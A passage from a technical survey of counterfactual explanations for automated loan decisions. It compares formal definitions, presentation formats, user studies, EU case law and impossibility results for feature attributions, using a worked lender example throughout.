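The remaining theorems link sets of axioms to types of explanation. Amgoud and Cooper divide counterfactuals into necessary reasons ("if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different") and sufficient reasons ("if it were the case that E, the decision would have been different"). Reasons can be global, concerning a whole class, or local, concerning a single instance. "Sceptical" local reasons guarantee a different decision across a range of cases, while "credulous" ones only need to produce a different decision in one.

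| Type | Axioms | What it cites | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | Values that everyone in the class shares | D = 2 |
| Sceptical necessary (local) | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | The person's own values, if replacing them always changes the decision | I = 3; D = 2; three larger sets |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | Values that keep anyone out of the class | D = 0; I = 4.5 with Y = 2; any larger set that contains either |
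| Sceptical sufficient (local) | Novelty, Strong Validity | New values that keep anyone out of the class | D = 0, alone or with other changes |
| Credulous sufficient (local) | Novelty, Weak Validity | New values that change this person's decision | I = 4.5; D = 0; three larger sets |

Each representation theorem says that an explainer satisfies the listed axioms if and only if all its explanations are of the corresponding type.

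The income of 45,000 euros is a credulous sufficient reason because it would get this applicant the loan. It is not a sceptical one, because the lender refuses someone with the same income who has just started their job and has missed two payments. The applicant would be in that position after changing jobs for the higher salary.

Local sufficient reasons can be derived from global ones. An income of 45,000 euros with two years in the job is enough for anyone to get the loan. This applicant already has the two years, so removing them from the global reason leaves the local one, "an income of 45,000 euros". Amgoud and Cooper prove that every credulous reason comes from a global one in this way. An ordinary counterfactual can therefore be the part of a general rule that the person does not yet satisfy.

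Nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons, including those of Wachter and colleagues and Mothilal and colleagues. These methods all rank the partial assignments, put the changes that work above everything else and return the top of the ranking. By a further theorem, an explainer does this exactly when it satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity. The methods differ in how they rank the changes that work. With the scaled distance from the original loan model, the small lender's search would return only the higher income, at distance 1.5, because clearing both missed payments is at distance 2. A method that counts changed features would return both changes. Of the five types, Amgoud and Cooper describe the sceptical necessary, global sufficient and sceptical sufficient reasons as new.

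The types also differ in how hard they are to compute. Amgoud and Cooper consider a classifier given as a logical formula over yes-or-no features. Checking that a change works for one person is then quick. Checking that it works for everyone, or that it is the closest, is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is always fast. Finding an explanation is NP-hard for every type except the sceptical sufficient reason. If any such reason exists, reversing every feature gives one. For the applicant, it would be 45,000 euros, a new job and no missed payments, which is correct but includes more than is needed.

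### How much the five types settle

An explainer returns feature values, and the axioms relate those values to the instance and the classifier. No axiom covers whether the values appear in a table, a sentence or an image. Counterfactuals can therefore be defined exactly without specifying a display format, which supports the narrower claim that "counterfactual" does not name a format.

Counterfactuals under this definition are still not all of one kind. "You would have got the loan with no missed payments" could be either a credulous reason, which is a claim about this applicant, or a sceptical one, which is a claim that the lender approves everyone with a clean record. A necessary reason identifies what would have to go but not what should replace it, so it does not contain a changed input.

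The count of five families depends on the choice of axioms. Six of the nine axioms are new to the paper, and some of the representation theorems follow almost directly from the definitions. Strong Validity, for example, restates the definition of a global sufficient reason. Amgoud and Cooper's proofs also include an explainer outside the five families. It returns the current values of features that some successful change would replace, and it satisfies Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility. Amgoud and Cooper consider such reasons uninformative because they leave out the new values that would work. That is a fair objection to using the reasons as advice, but an applicant who suspects discrimination may only want to know whether some other value of "race" would have changed the decision. When a reason cites a single feature, this is the same test that Baron uses for a cause.

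Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, where they exist, seem to suit people best. They cite earlier findings that people prefer short explanations, and a necessary reason covers every possible replacement at once. On the full loan model, though, the refused applicant has no necessary reasons. Whichever of the applicant's figures the lender cites, it would still refuse if those figures were worse, such as a lower income or a third missed payment. Grouping the values into ranges would help, since replacing "at least two missed payments" with "at most one" does change the decision. But someone would have to choose the ranges to match the lender's decision boundary.

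The formal query also doesn't include a foil, which here is the outcome the applicant wants. It contains only the applicant and the refusal, so a change to any other class satisfies it. If the lender also offered a smaller loan to applicants earning 35,000 euros, that income would count as a counterfactual even for an applicant who had asked about the full amount.

With only two outcomes, a global sufficient reason against refusal is also a condition that guarantees approval. In the small lender's case, "no missed payments" (D = 0) explains both what would have changed the decision for the refused applicant and why an approved applicant with a clean record got the loan. The same literal therefore answers both "why not" and "why", although Amgoud and Cooper begin by separating explanations that answer "why" from counterfactuals that answer "why not".

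## The same counterfactual as table, sentence, rule, score and image

If "counterfactual" does not name a format, it should be possible to change the format of a counterfactual and keep its content. The loan model gives a way to check. Suppose the applicant's two missed payments stay on record. One of the smallest changes that would then earn approval is an income of 40,000 euros with three years in the job, since 8 + 3 − 6 − 5 = 0. The lender could set this out in two columns:

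| Your application | An application we would approve |
|---|---|
| Income of 30,000 euros | Income of 40,000 euros |
| Two years in the job | Three years in the job |
| Two missed payments | Two missed payments |

It could also choose one of four other versions:

| Version | What the applicant reads | What drops out | What comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "We would have approved you if you had earned 40,000 euros and had spent three years in the job." | The current figures and the missed payments | A verb, which can turn a description into advice |
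| Rule | "We approve anyone with at least 40,000 euros, at least three years in the job and at most two missed payments." | The applicant's own figures | A claim about every applicant in that region |
| Ranges | Income: 40,000 euros or more. Years in the job: 3 or more. Missed payments: 0 to 2. | The applicant's own figures | Room to miss the exact target |
| Scores | Income: +2. Years in the job: +1. | The new values | Each change's share of the three missing points |

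The table and the sentence describe a single changed input. The rule and the ranges describe a whole region, and the search that found the changed input gives no evidence about the rest of that region. The rule is true of this lender only because the score always rises with income and years in the job and falls with missed payments. The rule also leaves out some applicants whom the lender would approve, such as one with an income of 45,000 euros and two years in the job. An applicant who reads the ranges as a full list of acceptable values would wrongly conclude that the lender rejects everyone outside them.

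The five versions differ in content as well as format. The table and the sentence present the same information in different ways. Replacing a point with a region changes the information itself, and a lender could present that region in a table or a sentence too.

### Sentences from templates

People who put a counterfactual into words tend to drop parts of it. In *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023), 33 undergraduates saw counterfactuals as tables and charts or as basic text, then wrote advice for refused loan applicants. Of the 108 responses analysed, 39 included only the new values and five included the old values as well. Another 23 were vague about the amounts, and 20 left out some of the features or actions.

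The team then built a system that fills in sentence templates. Someone first sorts the features by hand into four categories, and the category determines the template. The examples below follow the paper's templates:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Directly changeable | "Reduce loan amount from 13,500 to 12,000." |
| Indirectly changeable | "Take steps to increase income from 30,000 to 40,000." |
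| Unchangeable, not sensitive | "Having a value of 1 for missed payments would provide a better chance of approval compared to a value of 2." |
| Unchangeable, sensitive | "Your ethnicity has contributed to rejection." |

Of the 131 features in six public datasets, Salimi and colleagues counted nine as directly changeable and 72 as indirectly changeable. Plain instructions such as "increase your income" therefore suit few features.

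The last two templates also alter the content. The lender would certainly approve this applicant with one missed payment, so "a better chance" is too weak. The sentence about ethnicity is no longer a counterfactual, because it contains no changed value. This could mislead someone whose counterfactual requires both a different ethnicity and a higher income. That person could follow the remaining advice, earn more and still be refused.

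In a second study, 54 people rated explanations about heart disease, student performance or credit risk. Some saw the templates, and the others saw text that treated every feature as changeable, including parents' education. The templates scored significantly higher for feasibility in all three domains and for acceptability in health and education. The gains in articulation and sensitivity were not significant. Each group had about nine people, and the team did not assign them at random. Because the templates also changed what the text recommended, the ratings can't show how much the wording itself helped.

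### From a point to a region

LORE, which reports rules that hold near one input, comes from Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. It needs only the ability to run the model, and works in four steps:

1. Generate about 1,000 invented cases close to the real one, aiming for half with the same decision and half with the opposite decision. A genetic algorithm, which is a form of evolutionary search, does this.
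2. Fit a decision tree to the model's decisions on these cases.
3. Follow the real case down the tree. The conditions along its path form a rule for the actual decision.
4. Find the paths that end in the opposite decision, and keep those with the fewest conditions that the real case fails. These are the counterfactual rules.

In an example much like Buijsman's, the bank refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. Four paths in the tree lead to approval. LORE keeps the two on which the clerk fails only one condition, and drops the two on which he or she fails two. One of the remaining paths requires an income above 900 and the other a different type of job. LORE can also turn a rule back into an example by moving each failing value just past the nearest limit. For the income rule, this gives an income slightly above 900.

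However, the rules describe the tree, and the tree only imitates the model. Given people's actual inputs, the tree made the same decision as the model for 94.2% of the people concerned in data about criminal defendants and 92.5% in German credit data. Guidotti and colleagues define a separate test for changed inputs, which checks whether the model makes the opposite decision for an example built from a counterfactual rule.

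The loan model shows why the separate test matters. The lender lets extra income make up for fewer years in the job, so its boundary slopes. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate that slope with steps. Suppose the tree approves anyone with two missed payments who earns more than 40,000 euros and has spent at least two years in the job. This rule is correct for someone earning 50,000 euros, but for our applicant LORE would build an example with an income just above 40,000 euros and two years in the job. That example scores about −1, so the lender would refuse it. Turning the rule back into a point produces an example at the edge of the region, where the steps are most likely to be wrong.

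Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, allow for error in their definition of a counterfactual rule. A rule is valid if it covers at least a share ρ (rho) of realistic inputs and the model gives the desired output for at least a share τ (tau) of the inputs it covers. With τ = 0.9, the lender could refuse up to one in ten realistic applicants who satisfy the rule, so a sentence that presents the rule as a promise would overstate it. With τ = 0.99, the method gave more accurate rules than LORE and two other methods on eight of nine datasets, but stricter thresholds produce narrower rules that fewer people can use.

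The text version of a rule separates what must change from what must stay the same. In one example, a model predicts a low income for an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week. It would probably predict a high income if the person were married and had at least a bachelor's degree, as long as their age stayed between 40 and 51 and they worked 40 hours or fewer. Giving only a single changed input would not show how far age or hours could vary before the prediction became unreliable.

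The split between "change" and "keep" depends on the person. Under the loan rule above, our applicant has to change both income and years in the job while keeping missed payments at two or fewer. Someone earning 40,000 euros, with one year in the job and two missed payments, only has to stay in the job two more years and keep the rest.

### Scores for each change

*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) scores the feature changes in a counterfactual, whereas an ordinary feature attribution scores the applicant's current values. Its main method, Counter-Shapley, divides the change in the model's score among the feature changes. It does this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

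Let δ (delta) be the set of changes, K the number of changes in it, and M(V) the model's score after making only the changes in a subset V. The value of change i is

φ_i = sum over all V ⊆ δ without i of [ |V|! (K − |V| − 1)! / K! ] · [ M(V with i) − M(V) ]

where |V| is the number of changes in V. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result an average over every order in which one could make the changes. For the loan counterfactual, K = 2, both weights are 1/2, and the lender has to run its model on four inputs:

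| Changes made | Income | Years in the job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 2 | −3 |
| Income only | 40,000 | 2 | −1 |
| Years only | 30,000 | 3 | −2 |
| Both | 40,000 | 3 | 0 |

Raising income adds 2 points if it comes first (from −3 to −1) and 2 if it comes second (from −2 to 0), so its value is ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2. The extra year adds 1 point either way, so its value is 1. The two values sum to 3, the difference between the applicant's score and the counterfactual's. SHAP, a widely used attribution method that also uses Shapley values, starts from the model's average prediction, so its scores add up to a different total.

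A faster, greedy version makes the most helpful change first, then the next most helpful, and records the gain at each step. It gives the same scores for a linear model such as this one. With other models, the gain from a change can depend on the changes made before it, so the two methods' scores can differ.

The scores also depend on which output the lender divides up. If it used its decision, with 0 for refusal and 1 for approval, each change would get ½, because neither alone would alter the decision but both together would. So income counts for two thirds of the change in the score but half of the change in the decision, and an applicant who sees only percentages can't tell which one the lender measured.

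The applicant also cannot work back from the scores to the counterfactual. If another lender gave one point per 10,000 euros and required an income of 50,000, the income change would still score +2. Meulemeester and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the counterfactual and adding scores to it. One of their charts also plots the result of every combination of changes. For the loan, it would contain the four scores in the table above, so the applicant could see that neither change is enough alone.

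### Pictures

A picture of the loan counterfactual might have one number line per feature, with marks for the current and new values. It can show everything in the two-column table, as well as how large each change is. In Salimi and colleagues' first study, 85% of the students who saw both a table and a chart found the chart more useful for writing advice.

When the model's input is an image, the counterfactual is an image too. Some methods replace parts of a photograph with parts of another from the desired class until the classifier's output changes. Others use a generative model to redraw the image or a region of it. Swapping parts makes it clear where the change is, but the result may look like a collage, which the classifier would never receive in practice. Redrawing can look more natural, but may alter several things at once. If a redrawn face has a smile, different lighting and narrower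 eyes, the viewer can't tell which of these changes were needed to change the output.

A heatmap of the difference would show where the image changed but not what replaced the old content, much as Counter-Shapley scores leave out the new values. Finding out which alterations mattered would require undoing them one at a time and rerunning the classifier.

### Narratives from language models

Language models can write a fuller account than a template can, with reasons for each change. In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of original and changed inputs and asked them to explain the new prediction. One small model writes three drafts and another combines them. The researchers trained both on a larger model's output. The predictions came from a shallow decision tree, and DiCE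 generated the counterfactuals.

To check accuracy, the researchers made the language model return a structured list of the changed features, with the old and new values and the two predictions. A program compared this list with the true one. The figures below are the share of cases in which every feature change was correct:

| System | Income data | Titanic survival data |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, drafts only | 48.5% | 74% |
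| Smallest model, with a second model combining its drafts | 98% | 78% |
| The larger model | 86.5% | 59% |

The program did not check the narrative. Giorgi and colleagues assume that errors in the list indicate errors in the narrative, which is plausible, but the narrative can still be wrong when the list is correct. Their prompt also asks the model to assess each feature's influence and discuss interactions between features, and the list includes neither.

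Their own example includes claims that the test can't catch. The final narrative gives occupation as the main reason for a higher predicted income and adds that marriage brings financial stability. The researchers could have tested the claim about occupation by changing occupation alone in the decision tree's input. The claim about marriage concerns the world, and a decision tree that splits on marital status contains nothing about financial stability. A loan narrative could likewise list both changes correctly and then explain that a third year in the job proves the applicant's reliability, although the lender's formula only adds a point.

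Fifteen people also rated the narratives. The combined version averaged 4.4 out of 5 for overall clarity and coherence, the same as the larger model, while the smallest model's drafts averaged 3.0. These ratings measure how well the text reads, so a fluent but invented reason could score well.

### An experiment that varied content and presentation separately

In most of these systems, changing the format also changes the content. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) varied the two separately in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. They tested two types of counterfactual, a single point and a region, and presented each as a table of numbers, a templated sentence and a set of number lines. Within each type, the three presentations contained the same information, with the same colours and the same order of features. Each of the 252 participants saw one of the six combinations,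 chosen at random.

The participants played loan applicants whom a model had refused. The researchers generated a point and a region for each of 12 applications with a method called FACET, which guarantees that the model approves every input in the region. Participants then answered 12 questions. In four they picked the change most likely to win approval, in four they predicted the decision on a new application, and in four they said which feature of an approved application was most likely to lead to refusal if it changed slightly. The number of correct answers measured objective understanding. Agreement with five statements measured subjective understanding, and confidence was the number of times a participant chose "very likely" rather than "somewhat likely" in the four predictions.

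The table gives the average scores and the effect sizes. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for, after excluding the variation due to the other factors.

| Measure | Point | Region | Effect of type | Effect of presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (0–12) | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 | 0.002 |
| Subjective understanding (0–25) | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
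| Confidence (0–4) | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 | 0.001 |

All three effects of type were statistically significant, and none of the effects of presentation were. For objective understanding, a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence that presentation alone made no difference.

Part of the advantage of regions is logical because, as White and Garcez pointed out, a single point leaves the model's decisions on other inputs unclear. Many participants who were shown points guessed from how close an application seemed, while many who were shown regions checked whether its values fell within the ranges. Information that only the regions contained helped participants answer the questions, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well people read a point. It is still good evidence that changing the content can matter far more than changing the layout.

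Presentation still had some influence. Participants were more confident with regions than with points when they saw them in a table or a sentence, but not on number lines. This interaction was small but significant (0.048). Participants with number lines also finished the questions faster than those with sentences, averaging 6.0 minutes compared with 8.2, also a small effect (0.041).

Treating format as independent of content therefore works well as a first approximation, provided the designer holds the content fixed. VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately made their presentations similar, so their result does not extend to a template that removes a sensitive feature or a narrative that adds reasons. It also comes from one loan scenario, with lay participants in the United States.

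### What EU law requires

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) began when a customer was refused a mobile phone contract of 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The credit company told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

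On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that people in her position have a right under EU data protection law to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must give relevant information "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

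For credit profiling of this kind, the Court added that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the customer "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" used "would have led to a different result". This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court offers it as a possibility and prescribes no format. Under the general rule, information must be relevant and also presented in an intelligible form. But here the Court suggests that the right kind of information could itself be intelligible enough, so the two requirements are not entirely separate.

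The phrase can also cover several questions. A lender could state one change that would earn approval, answer the applicant's own what-if questions, or report how many points each change adds to the score.

A single counterfactual might still fall short, because the Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. The sentence "We would have approved you if you had earned 40,000 euros and had spent three years in the job" omits the missed payments, although they lowered the applicant's score by six points. The two-column table includes them, but only as an unchanged row, which is also how it would show a postcode that the lender ignored. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says that people must also understand how the system used their data. The press release is not binding, but a lender that wanted to meet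 this standard would have to add that missed payments counted against the applicant, whichever format it used.

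## Whether attributions and rules can answer what-if questions

A lender can tell a refused applicant how many points each feature took off their score, or state a rule that guaranteed the refusal, and still leave some what-if questions unanswered. If either explanation answered them all, counterfactuals would need no category of their own, because the applicant could read them off that explanation.

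*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that attributions can answer what-if questions. It treats attribution as a separate task from counterfactual explanation and from estimating the effect of an intervention.

Most attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, which is one or more reference cases. Suppose the baseline for the loan model is the lender's average applicant, who earns 40,000 euros, has spent four years in the job and has missed one payment, which gives a score of 4. Each attribution is then the feature's weight times the difference between our applicant's value and the average: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 for income, 1 × (2 − 4) = −2 for years in the job, and −3 × (2 − 1) = −3 for missed payments. They add up to −7, which is our applicant's score of −3 minus the average applicant's 4.

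The next table gives the lender's decision after moving each combination of features to the average.

| Moved to the average | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | Refused |
| Income | −1 | Refused |
| Years in the job | −1 | Refused |
| Missed payments | 0 | Approved |
| Income and years | 1 | Approved |
| Income and missed payments | 2 | Approved |
| Years and missed payments | 2 | Approved |
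| All three | 4 | Approved |

Income counted against the applicant, but an average income alone would not have changed the decision. The applicant can't tell this from just the three attributions. If the lender also discloses that the score was −3 and the threshold is 0, the applicant can see that an average income would have added only two of the three points needed.

If the applicant also knows that the score is linear, the attributions can also answer what-if questions about other values. Since an extra 10,000 euros adds two points, an extra 15,000 adds three, so an income of 45,000 would be enough. This fails only for a feature whose value is already average, because its attribution is 0 whatever its weight. Someone with an income of 40,000 euros, two years in the job and two missed payments has a score of −1 and an income attribution of 0, although an extra 5,000 euros would get them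 the loan.

### Scores for a prediction and reasons for a decision

Few models are this simple. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that attributions explain a model's score rather than the decision someone makes with it. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features for which resetting all of them to a default value, such as the average, changes the decision, but resetting only some of them does not. For our applicant, these sets are {D} and {I, Y}.

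They built three small examples with features A, B and C. Each feature equals 1 and has a default of 0, and the decision is "yes" if the score is at least 1. For each example they calculated the features' Shapley values.

| Score | Shapley values for the decision (A, B, C) | Sets that change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + 10AC + 10BC | ½, ½, 0 | {A, B} |
| AB | ½, ½, 0 | {A}; {B} |
| A + B − 2AB − AC − BC + 3ABC | ½, ½, 0 | {A}; {B}; {C} |

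In the top row, the score is 22, and the Shapley values of A, B and C are 6, 6 and 10. C has the largest value but never affects the decision, because either A or B is enough for a "yes" and C adds nothing without them. Knowing the score and the threshold doesn't help predict the decision without A and B. Subtracting their values from 22 leaves 10, which is still a "yes", but the true score without them is 0.

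Calculating the values for the decision itself removes C's misleading 10 but makes all three systems look the same. In the bottom row, C gets 0 even though resetting it alone changes the decision. C's effect is +1 in some orders of adding the features and −1 in others, and these cancel out.

The loan model has the same problem even though its score is linear. Suppose a stricter lender uses the same formula but approves only scores of at least 2. The attributions for the score are still −2, −2 and −3. The Shapley values for the change from refusal to approval are also the same for both lenders: 2/3 for missed payments and 1/6 for each of the other two. But an average payment record alone would be enough for approval at the original lender, while the stricter one would also require either an average income or an average time in the job.

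Fernández-Loría and colleagues found such a case in data from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals. They trained a model on past loans and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose estimated risk of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. SHAP gave each feature a value of 0.5, and changing either one was enough to get the loan approved. When they lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the SHAP values stayed the same.

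When all the features could change, that applicant had 15 counterfactual explanations and another had six. The two lists shared only one explanation, a smaller loan, even though SHAP ranked the same features as most important for both applicants.

The researchers accept that nobody designed attributions to explain decisions. Their own sets also depend on which default values someone picks. The applicant with 15 explanations had asked for $12,372 more than the average borrower, but only $1 more than a regression predicted for similar people whom the system would approve. With the regression's predictions as defaults, the loan amount was no longer part of any explanation, and the only one left was an income $32,926 lower than expected.

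### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large class of attribution methods and models, no way of interpreting the attributions can reliably answer what-if questions. The paper cites a practical case, a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

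The theorems cover attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients also has them under mild conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

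The theorems also depend on two assumptions about a window around one feature's current value, such as incomes from 25,000 to 35,000 euros. The first is that the baseline includes some values outside the window. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that show the behaviour in question inside the window and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

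Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has inside the window, for example whether the score rises or falls with income. The user may apply any rule to the attributions, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with one behaviour, that the rule correctly recognises it. Sensitivity is the same for the other behaviour. The main theorem is

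specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

Comparing the original lender with a second one illustrates the proof. The second lender gives the same points as the original for an income of 30,000 euros and for incomes of 40,000 euros or more. Between 30,000 and 40,000 euros, its points fall as income rises to 35,000 and then climb steeply.

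| Applicant's income | Original lender's score | Other lender's score |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 euros | −3 | −3 |
| 35,000 euros | −2 | −4 |
| 40,000 euros | −1 | −1 |

Measured against the average applicant, income has an attribution of −2 at both lenders. A raise of 5,000 euros would help the applicant at one lender and hurt at the other, but the attributions don't show which is which. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair of models always exists. Whatever a model does inside the window, its behaviour outside can be changed so that the average over the baseline produces any chosen attribution. Every method that satisfies completeness and linearity must then give that attribution.

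The attribution of −2 correctly answers one forward what-if question for both lenders, which is what would happen at the average income of 40,000 euros. This works because each score is a sum of separate functions and the baseline is a single case. The counterfactual "45,000 euros would have been enough" is also true of both lenders, so it does not tell them apart either. The theorem therefore does not show that a single counterfactual describes a model's local behaviour better than an attribution does. A counterfactual's only advantage is that someone has run the model on the changed input.

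The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined simple functions and trained models, where attributions might be more reliable. For the simple curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they proved that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods did about as badly as guessing on images.

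The experiment on raising a feature is weaker evidence than the theorem because it tested only one way of reading attributions, in which a higher attribution means an increase is more likely to help. That reading fails even on the loan model, where income has a negative attribution because it is below average, yet raising it helps. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline would have given the right direction. The researchers chose their reading because others use it in practice, so the result is a fair warning about that practice, but it may understate what a careful user could learn from attributions.

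The theorem does not cover linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Running the model on changed inputs, which amounts to asking forward what-if questions, also works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a ten-feature model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms.

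*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once.

### Building attributions from counterfactuals

Conversion is easier in the other direction. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, a team that includes the three makers of DiCE, treat the two as partial answers to one question: which features caused this prediction? They start from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation and measure a feature's role with two probabilities:

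necessity = Pr(the prediction changes when only this feature changes)

sufficiency = Pr(the prediction stays the same when this feature keeps its value and the others vary)

Necessity and sufficiency both depend on which alternative values are considered. Suppose each feature in the loan model can only stay as it is or move to the average, and the other features are equally likely to do either. Missed payments then have a necessity of 1, because moving them to the average always changes the decision for this applicant, and a sufficiency of ¾, because the applicant is still refused under three of the four combinations of the other two features. Income and years in the job each have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of ½. If income could also rise to 45,000 euros, its necessity would be above 0.

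Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods address necessity, while SHAP and LIME address sufficiency. In their example, a model predicts "yes" if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1. LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, scores x₁ at 0.34 and x₂ at 0.07, in line with their weights. But the total is 0.05 above the threshold, so lowering x₂ to 0.49 is enough to change the prediction, and a counterfactual search changes both features about equally often.

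One way to turn counterfactuals into attributions is to generate several and score each feature by the share of them in which it changes. For the sets {D} and {I, Y}, every feature in the loan model scores ½. The sets can't be recovered from these scores, because a lender with the sets {I} and {Y, D} would also give every feature ½. The scores also omit the values the features would change to, as do Counter-Shapley scores shown without the counterfactual.

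The researchers compared these scores with those from LIME and SHAP on 200 cases from each of four datasets. They generated the counterfactuals with DiCE and, on the three smaller datasets, also with the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues.

| Dataset | Features | Agreement between the average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 8 | Strong between all the methods; one feature, the loan grade, dominates |
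| Adult income | 8 | Strong between LIME and SHAP; weaker with the counterfactual scores as the number of counterfactuals grows |
| German credit | 20 | Below 0.25 between DiCE and either LIME or SHAP, and sometimes negative |
| Hospital admissions | 222 | Almost zero between LIME and SHAP; DiCE is closer to LIME |

On the German data, the two features that DiCE changed most often were ranked 13th and 18th by LIME. But on the same data, the 2017 counterfactual method agreed more with the attribution methods LIME and SHAP than with DiCE, a counterfactual method designed to spread its changes over different features. The low correlations are therefore poor evidence that attributions and counterfactuals are different kinds of explanation.

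Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. To measure necessity, they let the search change only one top feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let the search change all the others and measured how far the success rate fell. On the German data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, while all the features outside the top three had a necessity of almost 100% when changed together. Fixing a top feature hardly reduced the success rate on either the German or the income data, so its sufficiency was close to zero.

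This gap is partly due to the test's design, which compared one feature with the 17 that ranked below the top three. Allowing the top three to change together raised their necessity, but it stayed below 100% when the search had to find more than one counterfactual. The sufficiency test is similarly strict, because in a model with 20 features, changing other features can usually change the prediction.

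*GradCFA* (2026), which presents a method that produces both counterfactuals and attributions, reports closer agreement. The method's top-ranked feature was consistent with SHAP's on all three datasets. In the credit data, that feature was a record of an earlier default, and when it was held fixed, the search found no counterfactual within its limit. Whether the top-ranked feature is also the one that has to change therefore depends on the model and the data, so an applicant can't assume that it is without checking.

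### Converting rules into counterfactuals and back

Unlike an attribution, a rule guarantees a prediction. In the table at the start of this section, the rule "The lender refuses anyone with two missed payments and an income of 30,000 euros" holds whether the applicant has two years in the job or four. It therefore answers every forward question that leaves missed payments and income unchanged, and the answer is always a semifactual. It doesn't cover cases where either of them changes.

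A collection of such rules nevertheless contains information about counterfactuals. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the usual definitions. Let x be the actual input, z any other input and S a set of features:

S is sufficient if f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z

S is a flipping set if f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for some z

Bassan and colleagues call a flipping set a contrastive reason. A set is minimal if it stops qualifying when any feature is taken out. The table gives the minimal sets for the loan, where each feature either stays the same or moves to the average:

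- The minimal flipping sets are {D} and {I, Y}.
- The minimal sufficient sets are {D, I} and {D, Y}.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa, so either list determines the other. A hitting set of a list contains at least one member of every set on the list. For example, a set that hits both {D} and {I, Y} needs D and either I or Y, so the minimal hitting sets are {D, I} and {D, Y}. A set that hits both of those needs either D alone or I and Y together, which gives back {D} and {I, Y}.

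The formal proof uses Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults, but the idea is simple. Suppose a sufficient set shared no feature with some flipping set. Changing the flipping set while holding the sufficient set fixed would then have to both change the prediction and leave it the same, which is impossible. So every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every flipping set. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every flipping set, the features outside it contain no flipping set. Changing those features cannot alter the prediction, so the set is sufficient.

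The two lists are swapped for the stricter lender from earlier, which approves only scores of at least 2. Its minimal flipping sets are {D, I} and {D, Y}, and its minimal sufficient sets are {D} and {I, Y}. The Shapley values for the decision were the same for both lenders, but these lists distinguish them.

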